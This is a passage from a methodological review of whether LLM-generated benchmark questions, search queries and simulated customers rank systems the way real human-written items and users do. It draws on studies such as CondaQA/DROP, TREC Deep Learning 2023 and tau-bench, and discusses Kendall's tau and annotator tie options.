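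The instructions for the study include a passage about a fire that destroyed nearly everything a musician owned, "with the exception of a guitar and a prized Jaguar automobile." The question is whether he could use the Jaguar afterwards. CondaQA has three kinds of edit, which would work like this:

| Version of the passage | What it says | Could he use the Jaguar? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Everything burned except the guitar and the Jaguar | Yes |
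| Paraphrase edit | The same, without the negating phrase | Yes |
| Scope edit | The guitar burned too, and only the Jaguar survived | Yes |
| Affirmative edit | Both the guitar and the Jaguar burned | No |

The question and its four passages form a bundle. Under a measure called consistency, a model gets credit for the bundle only if it answers the question correctly for all four passages.

In DROP, a compositional edit adds a reasoning step to the question. For example, "How many touchdowns did the Lions score?" might become "How many touchdowns did the Lions score in the second half?"

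### Generating the items

Gill and colleagues used an April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. When they first gave it the guidelines written for human workers, only 3 of 16 CondaQA questions were valid. They got better results by splitting the task into small steps, generating more questions than they needed, and automatically filtering out the bad ones.

One of the researchers judged 72.8% of 114 CondaQA questions and 88.7% of 115 DROP questions generated with the final prompts to be valid. To be valid, a CondaQA question had to be about an implication of the negated statement, and a DROP question had to require reasoning about quantities in the passage. The share of edits judged valid ranged from 65.0% for DROP's compositional edits to 98.2% for CondaQA's affirmative edits.

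None of these criteria measures how hard an item is for a model. The DROP process included a filter for simple questions, but the researchers revised their prompts to raise validity, not difficulty.

### What the researchers preferred

Gill and colleagues recruited the 16 annotators, all researchers or doctoral students in natural language processing, through social media and personal contacts and paid them $16 an hour. They asked the annotators to imagine they were creating the benchmark themselves. Together, the annotators judged 63 pairs of questions and 125 pairs of edits, each with one human-written and one generated item in random order.

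For each pair, annotators chose the item that better fit the benchmark's definition, or rated the two equally good or equally bad. They also marked any item they considered invalid. The instructions said the goal was not to create items "that we suspect are hard for some model in particular." The rule is sensible, since a benchmark built around one model's weaknesses would be unfair to that model, but it gave annotators no reason to prefer harder items.

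The paper's percentages convert to the counts below. The last three columns cover only pairs in which both the annotator and one of the researchers considered the generated item valid.

| Type of item | All pairs: generated better | All pairs: human better | All pairs: tie | Valid only: generated better | Valid only: human better | Valid only: tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CondaQA questions | 11 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 3 | 4 |
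| CondaQA paraphrase edits | 10 | 6 | 15 | 9 | 3 | 11 |
| CondaQA scope edits | 12 | 11 | 8 | 11 | 4 | 4 |
| CondaQA affirmative edits | 9 | 6 | 16 | 9 | 1 | 14 |
| DROP questions | 8 | 6 | 18 | 7 | 1 | 14 |
| DROP compositional edits | 6 | 11 | 15 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| **Total** | **56** | **50** | **82** | **49** | **15** | **56** |

(The paper gives 20.0% as the share of affirmative edits won by the generated version, but that row then adds up to only 91%. Nine wins, or 29.0%, makes it add up and fits the valid-only figures.)

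Across all pairs, annotators showed hardly any preference. They chose the generated edit 37 times and the human one 34 times, and the generated question 19 times and the human one 16 times. When only pairs with a valid generated item are counted, they favored the generated edit 34 to 11 and the generated question 15 to 4.

The second comparison is closer to a finished benchmark, because a careful developer would discard invalid items. It also favors the generated items, because Gill and colleagues did not screen the human-written ones in the same way. Dropping pairs with an invalid generated item removed 35 of the 50 human wins but only 7 of the 56 generated wins. Annotators had judged only 18 of the 31 human-written CondaQA questions valid, but Gill and colleagues did not exclude the other 13 on that basis.

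Gill and colleagues think annotators liked the generated edits because these tend to be simpler and closer to the definitions. Human writers interpreted the definitions more loosely and sometimes added "extra flair." Gill and colleagues consider most of this harmless, and suggest that an annotator who saw a human edit alone might not notice the small flaws that stand out next to a tidier edit.

### How the models did

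To compare difficulty, Gill and colleagues collected crowdworkers' answers to generated items that one of the researchers had judged valid. They kept an item only if at least two of three people agreed on its answer. Five models then answered these items and human-written ones based on the same passages.

Each cell in the table gives the score on the human-written version, then the score on the generated one. DROP's F1 score gives partial credit when a model's answer shares some words with the correct one.

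| Model | CondaQA accuracy | CondaQA full bundles | DROP F1 | DROP question and edit both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 → 79.7 | 39.5 → 45.5 | 59.3 → 81.8 | 28.0 → 56.0 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 → 84.1 | 37.2 → 47.7 | 61.7 → 84.8 | 34.0 → 60.0 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 → 83.1 | 41.9 → 52.3 | 74.3 → 90.9 | 60.0 → 76.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 → 81.4 | 51.2 → 36.4 | 50.5 → 74.6 | 28.0 → 30.0 |
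| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.7 → 76.3 | 39.5 → 38.6 | 57.9 → 75.8 | 22.0 → 44.0 |

The five models generally scored higher on the generated questions in both benchmarks. The main exception was Llama, which did much worse on the generated CondaQA bundles. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the items, but other models also scored higher on them, so its familiarity with its own writing can't explain the whole gap.

The gap on DROP was 17 to 24 points, but the human-written sample was unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on it and 83.1 on 1,000 questions from the ordinary DROP test set, close to its 84.8 on the generated questions. Gill and colleagues ruled out a bug but couldn't fully explain the difference. They needed questions for which people had already written compositional edits, and such questions may be harder than most. On a larger set of human-written DROP questions, o3-mini scored 84.3 and Llama 70.9, about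 7 and 4 points below their scores on the generated questions. Replacing all of DROP with generated questions might therefore reduce difficulty by much less than the gap in the table.

The CondaQA sample is more typical, since o3-mini scored 72.4 on it and 71.5 on the benchmark's full development set. But each version had at most 59 questions, and with so few questions, no single model's gain in accuracy is large enough to rule out chance.

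Screening may also have made the generated set easier, because the researchers removed questions on which people disagreed, and those are often the difficult ones. Some wrong answers on the human-written set may reflect faulty questions, but this can't explain most of CondaQA's difficulty, because people answer 91.9% of its questions correctly.

### Where the ranking changed

The five models ranked in the same order by F1 on the human-written and generated versions of DROP, but their order changed on CondaQA. Llama completed the most human-written bundles and the fewest generated ones, while GPT-4o went from last in accuracy on the human-written version to first on the generated one. Gill and colleagues conclude that synthetic benchmarks can't yet reliably replace human-written ones, even when used only to compare models.

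The CondaQA result is a weak basis for such a broad conclusion. It comes from only 43 human-written bundles and 44 generated ones, so a single bundle changes the result by more than two percentage points. The two models also appear to have been ranked for accuracy on different sets of questions, since GPT-4o's percentages are only possible if it was scored on about 43 questions per version, while o3-mini's imply 58 and 59.

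The ranking also depended on how the researchers ran the test. For the scores in the table, they asked about all the passages in a bundle in one chat. When Gill and colleagues used a separate chat for each passage, Llama completed 27.9% of the human-written bundles and 27.3% of the generated ones, and it no longer fell from first to last. GPT-4o still rose from last to third. The study is evidence that models can rank differently on a set of items people prefer, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

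### How an item can be preferred and easier

Pairs of questions from the paper suggest why researchers could prefer the generated items even though models found them easier. For one football report in DROP, a person asked, "How many more yards was the last touchdown than the first?" A model has to find the first and last of five touchdowns and subtract one distance from the other. The generated question asks how many touchdowns Kevin Smith scored. This question is clear and requires counting, but the report calls Smith's final touchdown "his second of the game," which practically gives the answer away.

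A CondaQA passage describes the volcano Pinatubo as inconspicuous before it erupted in 1991. The human-written question asks whether it is reasonable to assume that Pinatubo was fairly low "and/or lacking in the usual cone shape." The generated question asks whether it would have been a main point of interest on a geological tour. The human-written question is harder to read, but it requires the model to work out what would cause a volcano to go unnoticed.

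Human-written CondaQA questions averaged 27.2 words and generated ones 18.4. (For the Warsaw chatbot it was the other way round, because students who want an answer have no reason to write an elaborate question.)

An annotator who rewards clarity and close adherence to the definition may therefore be rewarding features that make an item easy. The prompts may also have made items easier. Gill and colleagues suspect that splitting the task into steps and checking each one made the output more valid but somewhat less difficult. It is plausible that annotators preferred the items that models found easier, but confirming this would take an item-by-item comparison, which the paper doesn't report.

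*SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026), a later benchmark, shows the same tension more directly. Bommarito, who cites Gill and colleagues as a warning, had 25 models write 62,899 documents to fit library subject categories. Even at equal length, the documents named their own category about three times as often as passages from Project Gutenberg, a collection of digitized books (19.1% against 6.1%). When Bommarito told one model not to use its assigned topic words as labels, the share of documents containing them fell from 82.2% to 4.4%. But across the two models tested, a blind judge found that this instruction also reduced how well the documents covered their assigned topics, by 11.7 percentage points.

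Bommarito's SHELF documents were much easier to classify than human-written text. A simple classifier scored 0.88 on them, compared with 0.51 on Gutenberg passages and 0.56 on library catalogue records. Yet 24 models finished in a similar order on all three, with SHELF correlating at 0.87 with Gutenberg and 0.77 with the catalogue. An easy benchmark can still rank models well, at least when they differ as much in ability as these did.

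### Newer generators and harder items

GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and nobody seems to have repeated the whole experiment with a newer one. Reasoning about negation, the skill CondaQA tests, is still relevant. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), current models changed their answer only 28.9% to 62.6% of the time when a prompt was negated so that the original answer no longer fit.

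Newer models can write harder questions when prompted to. *Ask-E* (2026) gave models a target difficulty and found that the strongest ones wrote substantially harder questions for the harder target, while weaker ones barely adjusted. *BenchEvolver* (2026) turned existing coding problems into valid, substantially harder ones. So the generated CondaQA and DROP items were probably easier because of both the instructions in the prompts and the limits of the model.

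Asking a model whether an item is hard is less reliable. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) compared models' ratings of items from a large reading and writing test with the items' measured difficulty. GPT-5.4 tended to rate items as easier than they were. *CHIMERA* (2026) used model judges to compare generated mathematics and physics problems with ones from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard human-written benchmark. The judges ranked the generated problems higher for clarity, well-posedness and depth of reasoning. Given Gill and colleagues' results, such a ranking shouldn't count as evidence that the generated problems are as hard to solve.

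Nor is a harder benchmark always a better one, since a question can be hard because it is ambiguous or has the wrong answer on file. Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBench*, had several models design test questions and measured how well each model's questions separated strong models from weak ones. Designers that produced more faulty questions tended to do worse at this, with a correlation of −0.62. (That figure rests on only six designers. Without GPT-5 mini, the best of them, it shrinks to about −0.15.)

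In tests for people, approval, difficulty and usefulness don't always go together. *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty* (2026) cites earlier evidence that students sometimes score lower on generated questions that experts had reviewed favorably. *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025), a field study with about 1,700 college students, found that generated questions were somewhat easier than expert-written ones but better at separating stronger from weaker students.

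Preserving the order of models has proved difficult even when it is the explicit goal. *EvalBuilder* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave five models up to 16 hours each to build short, cheap substitutes for two expensive benchmarks of software and command-line work. The builders could see the true scores of seven of the ten models to be ranked. The best substitute, by Claude Opus 4.7, put 69% of pairs of models in the right order, and five of the ten substitutes did worse than the 50% expected by chance. A capable model can therefore write a benchmark, check it against known results and revise it for hours, and still get the order wrong. These figures don't show how well a modern generator would do on CondaQA, because replacing hours of work with short questions is much harder than rewriting CondaQA.

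## Search and customer service: whether synthetic and real users give the same scores

Developers can also check synthetic queries without asking annotators about them, by running the same systems on synthetic and real queries and comparing the scores. *Auto-Arena* did this on a very small scale, with one pair of models and no real user queries. Search engine researchers have gone much further. In *Multilingual and Domain-Agnostic Tip-of-the-Tongue Query Generation for Simulated Evaluation*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) give the usual reasoning that if synthetic queries are a good substitute for real ones, they should rank search systems in a similar order.

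### Kendall's tau

Researchers often measure how well two orders match with Kendall's tau. It takes every pair of systems and checks whether both query sets put the same one ahead. If there are no ties,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Suppose four search systems get these invented scores:

| System | Real queries | Synthetic queries |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.80 |
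| B | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.55 |

Four systems make six pairs. The two query sets rank five of them the same way, but B scores higher than C on real queries and lower on synthetic ones. Tau is therefore (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. It would be 1 if the orders were identical and −1 if one were the reverse of the other. Random orders give about 0 on average.

Tau depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. Every system in the example scores at least 0.16 higher on the synthetic queries, and tau would be the same if every synthetic score were 0.16 lower. A reversed pair counts the same whether the two systems' scores are nearly equal or far apart.

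### TREC Deep Learning 2023

TREC's 2023 deep learning track, a contest in finding passages that answer a query, included both real and synthetic queries (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of the TREC 2023 deep learning track*). The real queries came from Bing users. For the synthetic ones, the organizers drew 1,000 passages at random from a collection of 138 million and had GPT-4 rate how well each made sense on its own. GPT-4 and a much smaller model, T5, then wrote queries that the higher-rated passages would answer.

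Professional assessors rejected queries that looked unreasonable or had too few or too many relevant passages. They kept 31 of 97 synthetic queries (32%) and 51 of 147 real ones (35%), so the synthetic queries were about as usable as the real ones, though most of both kinds were rejected. OP-Bench's acceptance rate had no baseline of real queries for comparison.

Rahmani, Craswell and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation*, compared how the two sets ranked 31 of the submitted systems. With human assessors judging which passages were relevant, tau was 0.82. Thirty-one systems make 465 pairs, so the two sets disagreed on about 43 of them. (The track's overview gives 0.85, apparently because it counts four more systems that only reordered a supplied list of passages.)

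This is good evidence that synthetic queries can separate strong search systems from weak ones, but weaker evidence that they can separate close competitors, because the systems' scores varied so widely. On the full set of queries, scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.70 on NDCG@10, the track's main measure, which goes from 0 to 1 and rewards a system for putting the most relevant passages near the top of its first ten results. Almost any sensible set of queries would rank a system scoring 0.70 above one scoring 0.24. The 31 systems were also less varied than a group that size could be, since three teams submitted 30 of them.

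Rahmani and colleagues don't report how well two separate samples of 51 real queries agree with each other. Two real samples would disagree on some pairs by chance. If their tau were also about 0.82, the synthetic queries would match a real sample as closely as another real sample does.

### When only one passage counts as right

Human relevance judgments are expensive, so Rahmani and colleagues also tried a free alternative called sparse judgments, which count only the passage from which the model wrote the query as relevant. With these judgments, tau fell from 0.82 to 0.16, which for 31 systems is compatible with no relationship (p is about 0.2 by the usual approximation).

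The assessors' judgments suggest why. They found an average of about 19 perfectly relevant passages for each synthetic query, so a system could fill its first ten results with such passages and still score zero if the source passage was not among them.

If many documents in a collection answer the same question, the synthetic queries may therefore get the blame for a fault in the marking.

Rahmani and colleagues next had GPT-4 judge the passages retrieved for the synthetic queries. Tau against the fully human test was 0.86, slightly higher than when humans judged the passages. But GPT-4 often disagreed with the assessors about individual passages. On synthetic queries, kappa was only 0.26, and GPT-4 gave the top grade to just 28% of the passages that the assessors had graded that highly. Such errors change a ranking little if they affect all systems about equally.

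### Higher scores in much the same order

*Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, the 2025 follow-up, examined the same 82 queries in more detail. GPT-4's queries averaged 10.7 words and the real ones 5.8. T5's averaged 5.7, but the organizers had selected them to match the lengths of earlier real queries, so this average is weak evidence of how long T5's queries would be without that selection.

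The follow-up found that systems tended to score higher on the synthetic queries, and higher again when GPT-4 judged the results. It used a statistical model to separate these effects. Replacing human judges with GPT-4 raised NDCG by an estimated 0.21, although the size of the effect also depended on features such as query length. With human judges, GPT-4's queries scored an estimated 0.06 higher than the others. Most of the inflation in a fully synthetic test may therefore come from the judge rather than the queries. (The papers disagree about T5. Craswell and colleagues found its queries harder than real ones, while the follow-up describes both models' queries as easier.)

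GPT-4 may also have favored systems built on GPT models when it acted as judge. It gave them an extra 0.03 on average precision, though it showed no clear preference on NDCG. Rahmani and colleagues had reported little or no bias of this kind a year earlier. The new evidence is suggestive at best, because the statistical model treats a query's scores from 35 systems as if they came from separate queries. As with SCAN's votes, which had a similar problem, the p-values are probably too small.

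The follow-up concludes that bias matters more for absolute scores than for comparisons between systems. A bias that adds 0.2 to every score doesn't change the order, and one that adds 0.03 only to systems of one type can reverse a pair only when the two are less than 0.03 apart. But a bias that small could still change the order near the top of a leaderboard. The track's two best passage-ranking systems were less than 0.01 apart on average precision.

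*STCALIR* (2026), which describes a test collection for Algerian law, says that such a collection is mainly for comparing systems, not for reproducing their exact scores. A comparison may be enough for a developer choosing between two search engines, but a developer deciding whether a medical chatbot is accurate enough to release needs the score itself to be right.

### A university assistant and a fixed list of pages

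Even the comparison between systems can be wrong if users concentrate on a few topics. The synthetic questions that Kucia and Gawlik generated for their Warsaw chatbot covered 165 web pages and documents. The students' questions that they could match to a page covered only 53, and a quarter of them matched the academic calendar. The three most requested pages accounted for 44.4% of the students' questions but only 15.1% of the synthetic ones.

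The mix of topics differed too. Class schedules made up 27.0% of students' questions and 8.3% of the synthetic set. Internships came up more than four times as often in the synthetic set as in students' questions, and thesis procedures five times as often.

Kucia and Gawlik tested three ways of searching the faculty's pages and measured how often the right page appeared in the first five results. They also calculated the score of a system that ignores the question and always returns the five most requested pages.

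| Method | Synthetic questions | Students' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same five pages | 0.233 | 0.545 |
| Search by meaning, ChromaDB | 0.820 | 0.527 |
| Search by meaning, Qdrant | 0.849 | 0.545 |
| Search by meaning and keywords, Qdrant | 0.896 | 0.527 |

All three search methods look excellent on the synthetic questions, but none beats the fixed list on the students' questions. The list has an unfair advantage because it is chosen using the same questions it is scored on. Even so, a developer with only the synthetic results would not know how close the search methods and the list are on the students' questions.

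The size of the synthetic set doesn't explain the difference. When Kucia and Gawlik drew 1,000 random samples of 165 synthetic questions, the combined method never scored below 0.824.

The combined method wins on synthetic questions but trails Qdrant's search by meaning on the students' questions, 0.527 to 0.545. With 165 student questions, that gap is three questions, which is too small to support the paper's claim that the ranking inverts. The safer conclusion is that keyword matching brought no visible benefit for students, although the combined method took 2.70 seconds per query instead of 1.57.

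The marking may also explain some of the drop. Each question had a single correct page, which suits a detailed question written from that page. But a student who types "Timetable?" might be happy with any of several pages, and the system would be marked wrong if it returned one other than the designated page. The scores also leave out the 49% of students' questions that had no matching page, though a real assistant would still have to handle them.

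### The Danish encyclopedia

Unlike the Warsaw team, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) had logs from a working system. In *The Coverage Illusion*, they compared 1,000 queries that people had sent to the Danish National Encyclopedia's search assistant with three synthetic sets of the same size.

GPT-5.2 wrote the first set from encyclopedia articles. Its prompt included real queries as examples of style, but the results were long and full of instructions. One was a request for a yes-or-no answer, with a brief justification, on whether impressionism differed fundamentally from earlier European painting. GPT-3.5 Turbo then rewrote every query as a short keyword phrase and as a natural question.

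| | Real | GPT-5.2's originals | Keyword version | Conversational version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in words | 7.0 | 21.5 | 6.5 | 14.4 |
| Single word | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Well-formed sentence | 21.0% | 65.3% | 38.1% | 97.5% |
| Keyword style | 40.4% | 39.7% | 94.8% | 4.8% |
| Contains a question mark | 29.8% | 85.5% | 10.6% | 98.7% |

Some of the real queries are a single word, some are a phrase like "Human anatomy," and some are full questions. Each rewritten set is much more uniform.

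The practical question was whether to use a language model for every search. In one method, HyDE, a model writes an imaginary answer and the system looks for articles that resemble it. This finds more but is slow. The alternative, a cascade, starts with an ordinary search and uses a language model only if that search finds nothing.

On real queries, the cascade's answers scored 0.14 points higher than HyDE's on a five-point scale, and the cascade took about a third less time. The two were practically tied on the conversational queries. HyDE led by 0.05 on GPT-5.2's original queries and by 0.14 on the keyword queries. A developer choosing on answer quality alone would therefore have picked the cascade after testing with real queries, but HyDE after testing with keyword queries.

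The keyword set came closest to the real queries in average length but gave the most misleading result. HyDE found articles for a larger share of queries than ordinary search did, by 14.2 percentage points on the real queries and 32.9 points on the keyword queries. Hussain and Nielbo attribute the difference to vocabulary. Users tend to name a topic that has its own article, which ordinary search finds easily. A synthetic phrase like "impressionism French painting 19th-century style" describes the topic in words that may match the article less well.

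The paper's headline figures overstate the contrast between synthetic and real queries. According to the paper, synthetic queries suggest that over 90% of searches need a language model's help, when only 27.8% of real ones do. The 27.8% is the share of real queries for which ordinary search found nothing. By the same measure, the synthetic sets ranged from about 21% to 38%, according to counts in the paper's appendix. The 90% seems to reflect how often searches with a language model's help found something. The reversal between HyDE and the cascade is better evidence of a contrast, because it uses the same measure throughout.

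(A language model scored the answers. Three people who checked 100 of them gave similar scores, and a second model put the search methods in the same order on real queries.)

### Simulated customers on tau-bench

Some tests need a user who can hold a conversation. In tau-bench, an AI agent handles customer service for an airline or a shop, and a language model plays the customer. The model gets a description of what the customer wants, talks to the agent, and stops when the matter seems settled. A program then checks whether the agent made the right changes to the company's database.

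Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in place of a simulator. They collected three of these conversations for each of 165 tasks, and ran the same tasks with 31 language models as customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2. It succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Most of the general-purpose models produced a higher success rate than people did.

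The simulators made the agent's job easier. About 29% of people's messages were three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When asked for identification, the human user gave only a name and a ZIP code, and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o answered in full sentences, explained that it had forgotten the order number, and finished in three turns.

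Zhou and colleagues paid the participants to play a part, so they were not strictly real users. Someone whose own flight has been cancelled may be less patient or try harder to explain. The researchers also used GPT-5 to screen out conversations in which people played their part badly, which may have removed some behavior that a real agent would face.

Four simulators built specifically to imitate people or play characters produced lower success rates than real users did. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble following the task instructions, not to greater realism. A simulator could therefore also match the human success rate by accident, if it were too cooperative in some ways and too confused in others.

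Asking for more realistic behavior did not fix the problem. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration when simulating users. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the share with dashes rose from 59% to 73%, compared with 1.7% for people, and the agent's success rates moved further from its success rates with real users.

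### What it takes to compare scores

SCAN's preference study needed only 20 real queries and five people with a spreadsheet. Comparing scores from synthetic and real queries requires enough real queries for stable results, several systems to rank, and a reliable way to grade their answers.

Real queries can be hard to find even for public research. He and colleagues studied searches by people who can describe a film or a person but can't remember the name. They wanted 150 real examples in each language, and when they fell short in some East Asian languages, they filled the gap with machine translations from English. They also used these examples to choose their generator's prompt, so the tau for the chosen prompt is probably slightly too high.

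Their Japanese results show why the choice of measure matters. Across 27 search systems, average tau ranged from 0.44 to 0.55, depending on how they generated the queries. At a tau of 0.44, the two sets of scores disagree about which system is better in more than a quarter of pairs. Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, ranged from 0.78 to 0.95. A few very good or very bad systems can produce a high Pearson correlation even when the two sets order the rest very differently.

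*Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* compared four versions of a question-answering system that differed in how they retrieved documents. Synthetic and human-written questions mostly ranked these versions similarly. With so few systems, though, even a tau of 1 would be modest evidence, because two random orderings of four systems match perfectly one time in 24. When the versions instead differed in the language model that wrote the answers, the two sets of questions often ranked them differently, and sometimes partly in reverse.

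There are at least two plausible reasons for the difference. Retrieving more documents usually helped on both synthetic and real questions, which made the ranking of retrieval settings easy to reproduce. In the ranking of language models, GPT-4o was one of the models tested and had also written the synthetic questions. Developers who have shown that they can use a synthetic set to choose between retrieval settings still need to check whether they can use it to choose between language models.

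Zhou and colleagues could not test rankings because people talked to only one agent. They suggest testing many agents with simulators, repeating a smaller set of tasks with people, and reporting whether the agents rank in the same order. That would cost much less than repeating everything with people, but far more than showing annotators a few pairs of queries.

It would also require better scoring. Participants said the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that tau-bench's program marked as failures, and they judged a third of those it marked as successes to be failures or only partial successes. The program's score and the customer's judgment can reasonably differ, since an agent may be correct to refuse a refund that the customer wanted. But the rise from 63.6% to 77.8% is in the program's score, and the share of customers who would have been satisfied could be quite different.

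## How the design of the comparison changes the result

Seven of the studies described so far asked people to judge synthetic items against human-written ones. They made different choices at almost every step.

| Study | Shown with the synthetic item | Question | Possible answers | Annotators | Items | Agreement | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, Wang and colleagues | The real query it was modelled on | Which is better? Which seems human-written? | First, second, both excellent, both inadequate | 5 | 20 pairs | Only totals published | None |
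| Genie, Yehudai and colleagues | A human question on the same content | Which did a human write? | First or second | 1 | 100 or 300 pairs | One annotator | None |
| Auto-Arena | Nothing | Who wrote it? | AI, real life, cannot tell | 2 | 60 questions | κ = −0.11 | None |
| TREC 2025, Upadhyay and colleagues | Nothing | Who wrote it? | Human, automated, not sure | 3 | 50 narratives | Majority verdict | None |
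| MAPLE, Wei and colleagues | A human-written query | Which is more realistic? | First, second, equal | 2, plus a third for disagreements | 50 pairs | κ = 0.24 | Direct model output |
| Political prompts, Chalkidis | A real and a templated prompt on the same topic | How likely is it that a person typed this? | Ranks 1 to 3, ties allowed | 3 | 120 sets | W = 0.21 | Templated prompts |
| CondaQA and DROP, Gill and colleagues | A human-written item | Which fits the benchmark's definition better? | First, second, equally good, equally bad | 16 | 188 pairs | One judgment per pair | None |

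No two of these studies differ in just one design choice, so we can't isolate the effect of any one choice by comparing their results. For example, MAPLE's annotators called 78% of pairs a tie and SCAN's called 52% a tie on realism, but the two studies used different queries, questions and annotators. Comparisons within a single study, where they exist, are more informative.

### What the annotator sees next to the query

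Showing a synthetic query beside its own source keeps the type of task constant, and if the generator stays close to the source it keeps the topic constant too. But the source can give the game away. Take an invented pair:

"good way to learn guitar as an adult w bad hands"

"What is a good way to learn guitar as an adult with bad hands?"

When a synthetic query is shown beside the real query it was based on, a shared phrase like "bad hands" makes it clear that one is a rewrite of the other. People usually tidy a draft when they rewrite it, so the annotator can guess that the messier query came first. If the annotator is asked which query is better, the synthetic one looks like an improved draft and wins easily. It might look ordinary next to a different user's query.

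SCAN's generator had less opportunity to copy because it took details from three other queries and was instructed to write something different even if the original already fitted. But it also had to make each query challenging and at least as long as its reference, which could make the result look like an improved draft. The study can't show how much these two requirements contributed to the 49 to 9 result on quality.

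Matching on topic avoids this problem. In the study of political prompts, the prompts in each set shared a topic, an intent and a user stance, and the interface displayed all three above them. Chalkidis told annotators not to reward a prompt for fitting these labels. But it is hard to find enough real queries to match. Of the 80 different real prompts, 55 appeared once and the other 25 filled the remaining 65 places, some appearing up to four times. An odd-looking real prompt can then count against the real prompts several times.

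Wei and colleagues don't mention matching queries by topic in their realism test. An annotator could have compared a query about reinforcement learning with one about image generation, and found the one from their own field more natural. With random pairing, this shouldn't favor real or synthetic queries on average, but it adds noise.

Matching also hides differences in what people ask about, such as the academic calendar questions missing from the Warsaw set. Kucia and Gawlik also note that nearly half of their students' questions called for live information or an explicit refusal, while questions generated from documents are answerable by definition. A developer who pairs only queries with a counterpart in the other set will never show annotators these cases, so counting unmatched queries is useful.

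A comparison between query generators is fairer when each one covers the same domains. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Tip-of-the-Tongue track* (2026) describes a contest in finding things whose names people have forgotten, which used 50 domains with six Wikipedia pages in each. In each domain, GPT-4o wrote queries for three pages and a small Llama model wrote them for the other three, so neither model got easier domains.

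The remaining option is to show each query alone. No neighboring query can then influence the annotator, but the developer needs to mix in real queries to know what a normal score is. *PQR* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this design to test a generator meant to produce realistic questions that an online shop's assistant would answer badly. Three e-commerce experts rated 50 queries from this generator and 50 from each of four others, along with questions from real shoppers, on three-point scales for realism and relevance to the product.

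### What the question suggests

Wang and colleagues asked about quality and human authorship in the same questionnaire, with the same four answers for both. An annotator who has just called a query better may be inclined to call it human too. The published totals are compatible with this. Annotators 2 and 3 chose the original most often on both quality (four times each) and human authorship (ten and seven times), while annotators 4 and 5 hardly ever chose it on either. With only five annotators, this is suggestive at most, and some may simply prefer real queries.

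The experts in the PQR study seem to have judged their two questions separately. The last column of this table gives the average realism score that three language models assigned on a five-point scale.

| Source of the queries | Realism, experts (1–3) | Relevance, experts (1–3) | Realism, models (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real shoppers | 2.69 | 2.71 | 4.51 |
| PQR | 2.50 | 2.68 | 3.66 |
| GEPA | 2.24 | 2.21 | 3.81 |
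| ACE | 1.66 | 2.48 | 2.66 |
| TAP | 1.55 | 2.68 | 2.31 |
| PAIR | 1.51 | 2.55 | 1.83 |

The experts rated TAP's queries as relevant as PQR's but much less realistic. They ranked GEPA second of the five generators on realism and last on relevance. Asking two questions together therefore doesn't always make one answer influence the other. But relevance to a product is a narrow property, while "quality" is so vague that annotators can judge it by whatever they are already thinking about. It is safest to ask different people the two questions.

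Guidelines can also teach annotators what to look for. Chalkidis listed typos as a possible sign of a real user but told annotators not to base their rankings on grammar or polish alone. In the first worked example, however, the top-ranked question was written in lowercase and had a misspelled word. Annotators may well remember that example better than the warning about grammar and polish.

A listed cue can work for one generator and fail for another. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) had seven simulated users attempt the same tasks as people in about 1,000 real chatbot conversations, then ran a grammar checker on the messages. Real users had an error rate of 9.17. The four simulators built on GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 scored between 2 and 3, so typos would have been a good clue that a message came from a human. But GPT-5.2, told only to act as a human user,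 scored 9.91, and UserLM, a model trained on real user messages, scored 10.77, so an annotator trained to look for typos would do badly on those two.

### Whether annotators may call a tie

Suppose annotators see no difference in 60% of pairs, prefer the real query in 25% and prefer the synthetic one in 15%. If they may call a tie, the real queries lead by 10 percentage points. If they must choose, and their guesses on the 60% split evenly, the real queries win 55% to 45%. The gap is still 10 points, but the guesses add noise, so the study needs about two and a half times as many pairs to measure it as precisely.

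Chalkidis allowed ties because forcing a distinction that annotators don't perceive "would manufacture signal." Random guesses would only add noise, but annotators who can't tell the difference may instead fall back on a stereotype or pick whichever query came first.

Forced choice has the advantage of recording weak hunches that people sometimes have but would not act on if they could choose a tie. It may therefore suit identification tests, where the researcher knows the right answer and can check how often the hunches are correct.

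Instructions also affect the number of ties. Chalkidis's guidelines described ties as "allowed and encouraged when appropriate," and people tied at least two of the three prompts in 83% of their rankings. The language models had almost the same guidelines and did so in 24%.

Ties are more informative when annotators can choose between "both good" and "both bad," as in SCAN and the CondaQA study. A tie between two queries that no user would send is a bad sign for the benchmark. A "can't tell" option would also help, because an annotator who doesn't know the field has no basis for calling two queries equal.

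Some researchers count each tie as half a win. MAPLE's 6 wins, 5 losses and 39 ties against human queries then become a 51% win rate. A result of 25 wins, 24 losses and 1 tie would give the same rate, even though the annotators would have seen a difference in nearly every comparison. Researchers who report such a win rate should also report the share of ties.

### The Bradley-Terry and Davidson models

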